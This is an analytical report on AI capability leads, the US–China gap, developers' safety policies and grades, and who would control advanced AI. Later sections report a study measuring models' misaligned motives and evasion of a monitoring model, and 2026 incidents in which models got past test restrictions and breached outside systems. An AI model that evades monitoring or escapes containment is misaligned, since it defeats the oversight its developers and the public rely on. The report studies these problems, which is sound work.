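In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score on the index, 167, two points ahead of the next-best model. At this rate of improvement, two points is a lead of 1.7 months. Models without reasoning improved at only 6 points a year, and at that pace the lead would have been four months.

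Researchers can also measure a lag directly by comparing release dates. The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, which has to be forecast. Published figures are usually backward-looking.

### The leading company

GPT-4 held the top of the index for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 models, including Claude 3 Opus, that took the top place between then and June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 stayed longest, at 98 days.

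Only nine of the 17 changes of leading model were between companies, according to the scores and dates that Epoch AI published in September 2026. In the other eight, OpenAI replaced its own model. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes all 17 as the lead changing hands, which makes it sound as if the lead moved between companies more often than it did. Between 29 February 2024 and 9 June 2026, OpenAI led on 668 of 831 days, Anthropic on 124 and Google on 39. The median time before a different company took over was 11 weeks, and OpenAI's last three spells in the lead each lasted about six or seven months.

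The leader's actor type and region never changed on this index. All three leaders are companies in the region that Kilian and colleagues labeled US-EU. An older Epoch AI table lists some Google DeepMind models as both American and British, but that doesn't change the region.

The top two models are often too close to rank. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160 on Epoch AI's index. Another edition of the index had GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, and by September Claude Fable 5 was ahead again, by 0.8. The 90% intervals for the two September scores are about 159 to 166 and 159 to 165, so the order could easily be wrong. Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, and notes that requiring a statistically significant increase would moderately lengthen several of the stays at the top.

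Other indices give a different order. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second. scaling01 points out that, as of July, 58% of this index's weight went to short coding problems and tasks for AI agents, and thinks it measures everyday usefulness more than general capability. That is reasonable, but an index of coding and agent tasks might be the better guide to who will automate AI research first.

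### The gap between the United States and China

For each day since 2023, Epoch AI measured how long it had been since the leading American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model, counting scores within one point as equal. This lag ranged from 4 to 14 months and averaged 7. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

Those figures stop around the end of 2025, when no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3. Several have since. The lags below come from applying the same rule to the September 2026 scores, for a selection of models that were each the best in China when they came out.

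| Chinese model | Released | Score | First leading model clearly ahead of it | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 (December 2024) | 1.1 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3-pro (June 2025) | 4.9 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 5.7 months |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 4.6 months |
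| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 5.2 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 4.4 months |

The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, and then drops. It was 7.1 months on the day before Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, released Kimi K3, 4.4 months on the day of release, and 5.9 months by 1 September. The average from January to the start of September 2026 was about six months. So the lag in 2026 was slightly shorter than the earlier average, but much longer than when DeepSeek-R1 appeared. (That model's lag of 1.1 months is below the four-month minimum in Epoch's older analysis, probably because the index has since changed.)

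scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's lag at 4.4 to 5.3 months, using a preliminary score of 155.5. The later score of 157.3 falls between the same two American models, so the range still holds. But a revision of 1.8 points is worth more than six weeks at the current rate of progress, about as long as the median model stays on top.

A backward-looking lag does not measure how far ahead the leader is now. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the lag stayed the same because the date when American models had passed Kimi K3's level did not change. But the gap rose from about 5 points to nearly 10, or from 4.4 months of progress to just over 8. The gap in months of progress is probably a better guide than the lag to how long a Chinese developer would need to catch up.

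Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reached a very different conclusion. According to Business Today (2026), it reported that the gap had "effectively closed", that American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that Anthropic's best model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. The 2025 edition took its headline gap from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. If the 2.7% also comes from Chatbot Arena, it is a percentage of a rating with an arbitrary zero point, so adding 1,000 to every rating would shrink the percentage without changing any model.

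Such a gap is also bigger than it sounds. If the best American model were rated 1,500, a 2.7% lead would be about 40 points, enough to win roughly 56% of its comparisons with the best Chinese model. That advantage is modest, but voters asking everyday questions may not notice differences in advanced mathematics or long programming tasks. The two findings are therefore compatible, because Chinese models can be nearly as pleasing to use while being months behind on hard problems.

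Lags also vary by subject. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks. scaling01 found that Kimi K3 matched Claude Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, but trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model on research-level mathematics.

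### Open models and Chinese models

Writers often treat the lag of open models, whose weights anyone can download, as though it were China's lag. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were four months behind the best models of any kind, averaged over the year to date. This method leniently counted an open model as having caught up unless the older model was significantly better. Requiring a strictly higher score raised the estimate to six months. The average gap was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

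Most leading Chinese models are open, so China's lag and the lag of open models are usually similar, but they can differ. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen3.7-Max private, and when the model came out in May 2026 it was 2.5 points ahead of the best open model. By the strict one-point rule, China's lag that day was 5.2 months and the lag of open models was 6.0 months. Some American models are also open, such as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, but it scored only 143.

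China's lag is how long developers there take to match an American capability, so it bears on the region variable. The open lag is how long it takes before anyone with enough computers can run a model with that capability, wherever they are. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, the open lag would probably grow while China's stayed the same.

### Models that developers have not released

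Every figure so far ranks public models by release date, but a company has a model before it releases it. scaling01 gives the example of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, though its employees had access to a version from 24 February. Epoch's index has no score for Mythos Preview, but scaling01 estimated a score of 161 from Anthropic's own figures.

On 24 February, the top public model was OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, with a score of 156. If the employees' version was already as good as the one announced in April, Anthropic was then about four months ahead of the public frontier, although the index shows OpenAI leading until June. But the February version may have been less capable, and OpenAI may also have had a better private model, so we can't infer that Anthropic was ahead.

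The effect on the gap with China depends on which country's companies hold models back longer. If American companies keep a model for three months before release and Chinese companies for one, the public lag understates the real one by two months. scaling01 suspects that part of Kimi K3's apparent progress comes from American companies delaying their best models over legal uncertainty. Epoch AI says its estimate of how far open models lag may be too low, partly because of unreleased models and partly because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which developers cannot prepare for.

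### Computing power and whether a lead can last

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that AI leads disappear too quickly to justify giving up safety rules for speed. It calls the opposite view the "durable lead assumption". Its main evidence is the Chatbot Arena gap, which fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. During 2024, the best American model's advantage also fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on a mathematics test.

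This happened despite a large American advantage in computing power, meaning the number of operations a developer's chips can perform. Computing power limits the size of the models a developer can train and how many experiments and copies of the finished model it can run. Abiri cites a May 2025 estimate by Lennart Heim of RAND that the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. Private investment in AI was also larger in the United States in 2024, at $109 billion compared with $9.3 billion in China. The American figure has since grown to $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global (2026).

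Abiri gives several reasons why these resources did not produce a longer lead. Training gets cheaper, so a follower can match an old model for much less than the leader paid. Training a model to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, cost $4.6 million that year and $450,000 in 2022. Knowledge also spreads through published models, leaks, hacking and researchers who change employers.

Epoch's estimates of the computing power used in training fit the first of these reasons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, probably used about a seventh as much computing power as GPT-5, which was eight and a half months older, and scored within a point of it. More computing power doesn't guarantee a lead. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, may have used over seven times as much as GPT-5 but scored 3 points lower. But the estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

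Abiri's figures show that particular advantages are short-lived, but they don't show that the lead is. A follower could match every American model after six months and still stay six months behind indefinitely, because the leader keeps releasing better ones. This is roughly what has happened since late 2025. His figures also end in February 2025, soon after DeepSeek-R1 cut China's lag on Epoch's index to about a month, and the lag later grew. The gap on a test must also shrink once both countries' models approach full marks, even if the follower isn't catching up in other ways.

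He has a stronger case that a short burst of speed would not put a country years ahead. The United States has had a tenfold advantage in computing power, yet its lead has been only months.

But the past may be a poor guide if AI systems begin to do most AI research. The leader would then have better researchers and more of them, since computing power would determine how many copies could work at once. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, which is 7 points, and automation doubles its speed to 28 points a year. If the follower can also double its speed once it reaches the level at which the leader did, it will be 14 points behind by then, but the lag will still be six months because the leader covers 14 points in six months at the new speed. If the follower has too few chips to speed up, it will be 12 months behind a year after reaching that level, and the lag will keep growing. Automated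 research would therefore widen the lead in time mainly if the follower could not copy the speed-up, which export controls on chips make more likely.

Secrecy could also widen a lead. If a leader kept its best model for internal research, rivals could not improve their own models by training them on its output, which is called distillation. Anthropic has reported such efforts by Chinese laboratories, and scaling01 thinks distillation explains at least some of China's progress, although nobody outside the companies knows how much.

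### Forecasts of the next leader

The available forecasts mostly extend existing trends, and their results can depend on the index used. scaling01 extended the trends on two indexes at the same time and got opposite answers about which country will be ahead in 2028. On Epoch's index, the trend lines for the United States and China never cross. Chinese models would reach 161, the estimated level of Mythos Preview, around March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027, and Moonshot would pass Anthropic as early as February of that year.

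Forecasts for individual companies are no more stable. scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's score was rising by 25 points a year and OpenAI's by 14, which suggests that Anthropic will pull ahead. But leaving out one model, Mythos Preview, whose score is estimated, reduces Anthropic's rate to 18 points a year.

Neither kind of trend gives the probability that a particular company or country will build transformative AI first. In the 2022 survey, which came closer to measuring this, respondents gave the West 49% and Asia-Pacific 34% after rescaling, but they answered before the measurements above existed. The Western lead since then is a reason to give the West more than 49% if transformative AI arrives within a year or two, but a weaker reason if it takes decades.

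### What a fixed leader leaves out

A model that keeps one company in the lead throughout is unrealistic for any period longer than a few months. Between February 2024 and June 2026, a different company took the top place in Epoch's index every 104 days on average. If changes came at random at that rate, a leader would have only about a 3% chance of staying in the lead for a whole year without interruption. Its chance of leading at the end of the year would be much higher, since OpenAI regained the top place every time it lost it before June 2026. The chance of leading at the end matters more for a risk model, because the risk depends on who leads when transformative AI arrives.

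Fixing the region or the actor type is safer in the short run. A modeller could reasonably assume that an American company will lead for the next few months, then increase the probability of a Chinese lead over time. Actor type needs separate treatment because a government could take over the leading company overnight, and no index would record the change.

The leading developer has a close rival at home and a more distant one abroad, but naming a single leader also usually implies a single follower. If complete precautions took ten months, a seven-week lead over an American company would count as about 0.17 in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and a six-month lead over China as 0.6. The American rival would limit the leader's safety more than the Chinese developer would, unless the American rival's enmity were less than about 30% of the Chinese developer's. So even if the United States doubled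 its lead over China, its leading company might have no more time for testing.

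## Whether developers differ in safety by company and country

A lead gives a developer time for precautions, but two developers with the same lead may use it differently. A risk model could give each possible leader its own value if developers' conduct so far has differed consistently. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows large differences between companies, and also a difference between American and Chinese companies. Some of the national difference probably comes from what each country requires companies to publish and how closely outsiders watch them.

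### How Anthropic tied pausing to its lead

Anthropic has written the size of its lead into its safety rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy dates from 2023 and describes the safeguards that its models need as they become more capable. The earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whether or not other developers did the same. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix on competitors, and in the wording of July 2026 Anthropic makes these commitments there:

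- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
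- If a competitor adopts a clearly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. So the two commitments to delay apply only when AI research is close to full automation.

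They also leave a gap, because Anthropic has promised nothing if at least one close competitor is careless, a situation most race models treat as dangerous. This could easily happen. If Anthropic had three close competitors, each with an independent 70% chance of being demonstrably careful, the chance that all three were would be only 34%. Anthropic would also rarely have clear evidence of a lead, since its competitors hide their unreleased models. It could hardly have claimed a lead in September 2026, when it and OpenAI were about two points apart on Epoch's index.

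Anthropic's reason for the change is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would determine how fast AI advances, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet. The argument is similar to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader whose precautions slow it by more than its lead loses the race to a more reckless competitor. But it also assumes that Anthropic's competitors would be worse leaders, and each of them could make the same claim about Anthropic.

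*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports a further argument for the rewrite. Under the old policy, reaching a capability threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. A strict rule might therefore have protected people less than a looser rule applied honestly. But the new policy has a similar weakness, because Anthropic judges for itself whether its lead is significant and would have a reason to judge it small if it wanted to carry on.

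An advocate of Anthropic's new policy acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always kept the right to revise the old one if other developers did not follow similar rules, but had let people think it was binding itself to pause. Under the new policy, Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, as it clarified in April 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The difference is that outsiders can now less easily accuse it of breaking a promise if it doesn't pause.

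### What the other developers promise

OpenAI's rules depend less on its lead than on what its models can do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or attack well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

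A developer's safety rules can still depend on its competitors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI kept the option of adjusting the requirements in its risk framework if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk did not rise. The leading developer could therefore loosen its rules because a follower was careless. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

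The trend is similar at most large American developers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a rating by a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached dangerous thresholds. It also described what each developer's policy covers and lacks:

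| Developer | What its published policy covers | A weakness the institute identified |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability thresholds, risk reports and outside review | Weaker commitment to pause |
| OpenAI | Safeguards at the High and Critical levels | Leaders can override the internal safety advisers |
| Google DeepMind | Dangerous capabilities, now including manipulation, misalignment and internal use | Unclear who could halt a release without the executives |
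| Meta | Threat models in more detail, including loss of control | No auditing mechanism |
| xAI | Thresholds for some dangerous capabilities | No procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek | No published framework | Reliance on government guidance |

Nobody outside the three Chinese companies can say what would make them pause. According to the institute, the companies' ratings largely reflect China's regulations rather than their own leadership on safety. It calls deferring to the government "complete passivity" as a strategy for very advanced AI. That criticism is fair if the government has no plan for such AI either. But a binding rule might restrain a company more than a voluntary policy that the company can rewrite. Anthropic, for example, published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, though most of the changes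 after February were small.

### How the AI Safety Index graded nine companies

The index is the broadest outside comparison of developers, with 37 indicators in six domains. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven experts in AI and its governance then gave each company a letter grade in each domain they covered, using absolute standards and choosing their own weights. The scores are averages of those grades, counted from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

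| Company | Home | Score | Grade, summer 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D |
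| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | not rated |

One company each from the United States, China and Europe failed the Future of Life Institute's safety assessment, and the institute concludes from this that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one". Average scores do differ by country, however. The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, and four of the five American companies scored higher than every Chinese company.

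Anthropic and xAI, both American, are 2.01 points apart, about twice the gap of 1.04 between the American and Chinese averages. The three Chinese companies are within 0.41 points of one another. If we group Mistral with the American companies, as Kilian and colleagues grouped the US and EU in their survey, the regional gap shrinks to 0.80. Region then accounts for about 22% of the variation in scores (measured by squared distance from the average), and differences between companies in the same region account for the rest. Without Mistral, region accounts for 43%.

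Nine companies are also too few to support a confident claim about regions. If we assigned the nine scores to the companies at random, the three Chinese companies would average 0.74 or less about 12% of the time.

For a risk model, however, the average American company matters less than the American company most likely to lead. Suppose an American company leads, with a 50% chance that it is OpenAI, 35% Anthropic, 10% Google DeepMind, 3% Meta and 2% xAI. The leader's expected score is then 2.3, compared with the American average of 1.78, and the gap with the Chinese average is about 1.6. The regional difference is therefore larger among likely leaders than among all rated companies. But it depends on which American company leads, since xAI scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

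The evidence on Chinese developers is weaker, because the AI Safety Index does not cover Moonshot, the leading Chinese developer on Epoch's index. A modeller who gave a Chinese leader the score of 0.74 would assume that Moonshot resembles three of its competitors.

### Where the regional gap is large and where it nearly disappears

The table shows the gap in each domain, with letter grades converted to points and averaged by country. The results are rough because an F counts as zero, although the reviewers' average may have been slightly higher.

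| Domain | Five American companies | Three Chinese companies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1.8 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Information sharing | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Existential safety | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Current harms | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

American companies do much better than Chinese companies on testing for dangerous capabilities, written frameworks and internal governance. They do only slightly better on current harms, which covers models' performance on safety benchmarks, protection of users' privacy and the handling of actual incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C- on current harms, above Meta's D- and xAI's F.

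One explanation is that the American advantage is mostly in documents. Another is that benchmarks for today's models don't measure what the documents are for. A company that tests whether its model could help somebody make a biological weapon may score no better on an ordinary safety benchmark than one that doesn't, until a model can provide that help. Both explanations are probably partly right. Companies also lose points in this domain for lawsuits and military work, and the wrongful-death suits described in the index are against American companies, possibly because their chatbots have more users in the United States.

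Existential safety and risk assessment seem the most relevant domains for loss of control. In existential safety, Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. If the lead moved from China to the United States, the leading developer would therefore have, at best, a poor plan for controlling very advanced AI instead of no credible plan.

### Thirteen models in the same tests

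Ratings of companies depend heavily on what they disclose, whereas researchers can give any available model the same tests. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), mostly at Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, did this in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*. They tested ten Chinese models and three American ones:

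- five Qwen models from Alibaba, two from DeepSeek and one each from MiniMax, Zhipu AI (Z.ai) and Moonshot
- OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro

They used 29 tasks to measure three factors, namely misaligned motives (such as seeking power), capabilities that could cause harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. A model's loss-of-control score is the three factors multiplied together:

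score = misaligned motive × harm-enabling capability × monitoring evasion

The scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, nearly a threefold difference. Multiplying the three factors exaggerates it, since a model only about 41% higher on each factor would score 2.8 times as high.

To check whether the scores were meaningful, Huang and colleagues also tested the models in 400 simulated cases in which an AI agent could take a harmful action and hide it. A case counted as a failure if the model took the harmful action and a monitoring model, GPT-4.1, missed it. The correlation between models' scores and their average failure rates was 0.84.

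The American models differed in safety. GPT-5.2 had comparatively low failure rates, while Gemini 3 Pro, which was about as capable, was more prone to loss of control. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was good at recognising monitored settings but much less likely than Gemini 3 Pro to act on this. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro differed mainly in evading monitoring, so capability cannot explain the difference. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also have similar grades on the AI Safety Index, which suggests that a company's grade is a poor guide to how its individual models behave.

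Chinese models varied too, even within one company. Letting three Qwen models reason before answering raised their scores for misaligned motives by 18% to 33%. Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B, which had failed in 32% of cases, on about 1,000 more examples for each of its three weakest areas. Its failure rate fell to 25%, and to 22% when they also told the monitoring model what to look for. If a few thousand examples can remove about a fifth of the failures, differences between models reflect choices that a developer could change in weeks, and a risk value based on one generation of models might not apply to the next.

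The study provides less evidence about countries. Half of the Chinese models came from Alibaba, three American models are too few for a reliable average, and more capable models get higher loss-of-control scores even if their developers are no less careful. The simulated cases also pushed models towards misconduct, sometimes with instructions that described it. They therefore measure how readily a model goes along with a harmful setup more than how often it would misbehave unprompted. An older OpenAI model did the monitoring and judged the results, and it may have spotted some models' misconduct more easily than others'.

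### Escapes, pauses and withheld models in 2026

The AI Safety Index stopped collecting evidence in June, and several highly rated companies faced safety problems over the next few months. Models from several American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, got past their restrictions during tests and reached outside systems. In the best-known case, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic said its own models had also broken into real systems during evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training After Hugging Face Breach & Astra Cybersecurity Concerns*.

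OpenAI slowed down several times afterwards:

- On 7 August it said that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its next model, Astra, which had not been involved in the breach. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.
- By 18 August it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) aimed at deployment for two weeks, and was holding back its largest planned run of this kind.
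- On 20 September a model in training got around its network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.
- It also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, as it explained in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that November.

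These events count both for and against OpenAI. Its containment failed in July, and failed again in September after it had tightened its controls. But it then accepted delays, and the work it paused in August was roughly the work that should stop under its framework, which requires safeguards during development for a model that may be Critical. So at least some of its written policy affected its conduct.

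The pauses also sacrificed fairly little progress. The frontier on Epoch's index advances 14 points a year, or about 0.4 points in 11 days, which is a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's two-point lead that month. The actual loss was probably smaller because some other work could continue. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra may have been a bigger setback, although OpenAI could still use what it had learned from the model. These cases don't show whether OpenAI would pause for six months with Anthropic a few weeks behind, which is the kind of decision the committee faces in *AI 2027*.

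Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because of its capabilities, which included finding thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and released a safeguarded successor, Claude Fable 5, to the public only in June. The US Commerce Department then ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days on national security grounds, and later applied similar restrictions to an OpenAI model, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some of the apparent caution in American releases therefore comes from the government. A modeller who attributed all of it to the companies would overestimate how careful they would be under a more permissive government.

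The highest-rated companies also had some of the most serious publicly known incidents. This doesn't refute the ratings, because a model has to be good at hacking before it can break out of a test, and leading developers build such models first. But a C+ for Anthropic and a C for OpenAI did not mean that either company could reliably contain its models.

### How much of the regional difference is real

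Disclosure rules explain part of the difference between companies. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices fit California's transparency law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. A Chinese company without such deadlines could have similar internal rules and publish none of them. But Mistral is in the EU, has published no full framework and came last, so disclosure laws cannot be the only reason companies differ.

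The Future of Life Institute tried to correct for this by giving reviewers an explanation of China's binding laws, technical standards and policy guidance. It also sent all nine companies a survey, which five answered, including Z.ai. Reviewers had less information about the four that did not: xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute acknowledges that it struggles to distinguish poor transparency from poor safety and must assume that official reports are truthful. A company's score may therefore be too low if it discloses little, or too high if it publishes an impressive document that it doesn't follow.

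Capability is a weaker explanation. A company with less advanced models has fewer dangerous capabilities to test, so we might expect Chinese companies to have the safety practices that American ones had when their models were similar. On Epoch's index, the best American models of December 2025 were slightly ahead of the best Chinese ones of May 2026. The AI Safety Index's winter edition, published that December, gave the top three American companies a C or C+. Six months later, no Chinese company scored above a D-. The panel and indicators changed slightly between the two editions, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Chinese companies' grades were also not catching up, since two of the three fell.

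Open release accounts for some of the remaining difference, because most leading Chinese models are open and anyone can train the safeguards out of an open model. One of the index's indicators is whether companies protect their safeguards against this. An American company that openly released its best model would face the same problem, so a modeller who already has a variable for distribution would double-count the risk by also attributing it to China.

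The graders' own views may also affect the scores. One of the seven reviewers works in China, and researchers elsewhere may know less about what Chinese companies do or trust them less. But this bias would have to account for about 0.8 points, close to a full letter grade, to explain the whole regional gap. Huang and colleagues' study offers a limited check on this bias because a mostly Chinese team ran it. They did not find Chinese models consistently safer, and they reported high failure rates for Qwen3.5-27B and low rates for GPT-5.2.

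Incident counts are the evidence most easily distorted by differences in detection and disclosure. Suppose two developers each have ten serious escapes in a year. One discovers 80% of its escapes and publishes 75% of those, so the public hears about six. The other discovers 20% and publishes 10% of those, so the public probably hears about none. The more open developer looks far more dangerous, although the other is less likely to fix anything. Both kinds of developer exist in the United States, but the problem is worse when comparing developers across borders, particularly where companies have no public whistleblowing channel. The number of known incidents would be a fair basis for comparing a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one only if outside investigators had similar access to both.

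## Control of the system under a company, a government or a coalition

No government or coalition of states is building the most advanced models, so we cannot compare their safety records with those of companies. We can still compare how each would control a finished system. The main questions are who can give the system orders, who can check those people, who could steal or seize the system, and what happens when the leading actor's interests change.

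| | Company | Government | Coalition of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives orders | The chief executive and senior staff | The head of government, ministers and commanders | A governing council, and the staff who run the machines |
| Who can check them | Directors, investors, employees, courts and regulators | Legislators, courts and civil servants, if they know enough | The other member states |
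| Who could take the system | Spies, insiders or the home government | Spies, insiders or a faction within the state | Spies, insiders or the state that hosts the machines |
| What happens when interests change | Owners can replace the managers or sell the company | A new leader inherits the system | Members can block decisions or leave |

These are formal powers, and they only work as a check if the people who hold them can see what the leader is doing and act in time.

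### Companies: profit, boards and regulators

A company has commercial reasons to take more risk than the public would want. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many of AI's potential harms fall on third parties, and a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. Suppose a catastrophe would cost the company $1 trillion and the world $100 trillion. A precaution that cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would be worth up to $1 billion to the company, but $100 billion to the world. A company that cared only about its own losses would refuse to pay $2 billion for it.

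A board can dismiss a chief executive who takes too much risk, but the dismissal may not last. OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* (2026) describes a similar reversal in November 2026 at Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI developers use. In its account, the board reinstated Jensen Huang less than two weeks after dismissing him over alleged misconduct, allegedly under heavy lobbying from the White House.

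Employees may be the strongest check on a leading AI company today. In the OpenAI case, they had more power than the directors because the company could not have replaced them all. But once AI systems do most of the research, a chief executive could ignore a walkout, so employees may be one of the weakest checks by the time the company has transformative AI.

Regulators can check a company from outside, and US regulators have more power in practice than the voluntary rules suggest. In June 2026 the president ordered a voluntary system under which officials examine advanced models before release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). That same month the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend a model it had already released. Companies also try to shape the rules. OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal oversight the day after the president's order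 (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026).

A company's interests can change with its finances. If it ran short of cash, it might sell its system to an army it had refused to supply, and its investors could replace a chief executive who objected.

### Governments: secrecy, theft and military use

A government can protect a system with security vetting, guarded sites and counter-intelligence that no company can fully match. These measures make theft harder but not impossible. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, passed its designs to the Soviet Union despite wartime secrecy.

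Secrecy that keeps spies out of an AI project also keeps out auditors, journalists and most legislators. If a company leads, a government can still demand documents or stop a release. If the government runs the project, the same ministers may be responsible for both its progress and its safety, and only courts and the legislature can overrule them. Judges and legislators without security clearance may not know about the decisions they could overrule.

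Military use adds to the danger. A government is more likely than a company to give the system weapons or access to command networks, because it has an army. An error that would be embarrassing in a chatbot could then kill people. Armed forces can also use AI that they did not develop, so military use is possible even if a company leads development. An analysis from Fudan University describes an American national security memorandum that calls for the rapid adoption of advanced models from several vendors, so that the armed forces and intelligence agencies do not depend on any single one.

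When a government's interests change, it still controls the AI system. A new president, or a general who has seized power, would inherit both the system and the authority to command it. How much this matters depends on the country's political system.

### Coalitions: vetoes, slow decisions and leaks

Proposals for a multinational AI project often take Intelsat or CERN as a model. Intelsat began in 1964 as a consortium of countries that shared communications satellites. Members had votes in proportion to their investment, and the American member started with about 61% of the votes but still needed the support of some other members for major decisions. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, gives each member state one vote. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results public.

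An AI coalition could not copy all of this. If it published its models as CERN publishes its physics, anyone could run them and the members would lose control of them. Intelsat's voting rules would be easier to copy and would probably appeal more to the United States, which is unlikely to give up its lead for one vote among twenty. But if one member held 61% of the votes and decisions needed only a simple majority, the coalition would in practice be a national project with foreign investors. If decisions needed two-thirds of the votes, that member could block any decision but would need partners with about 6% of the votes to pass one.

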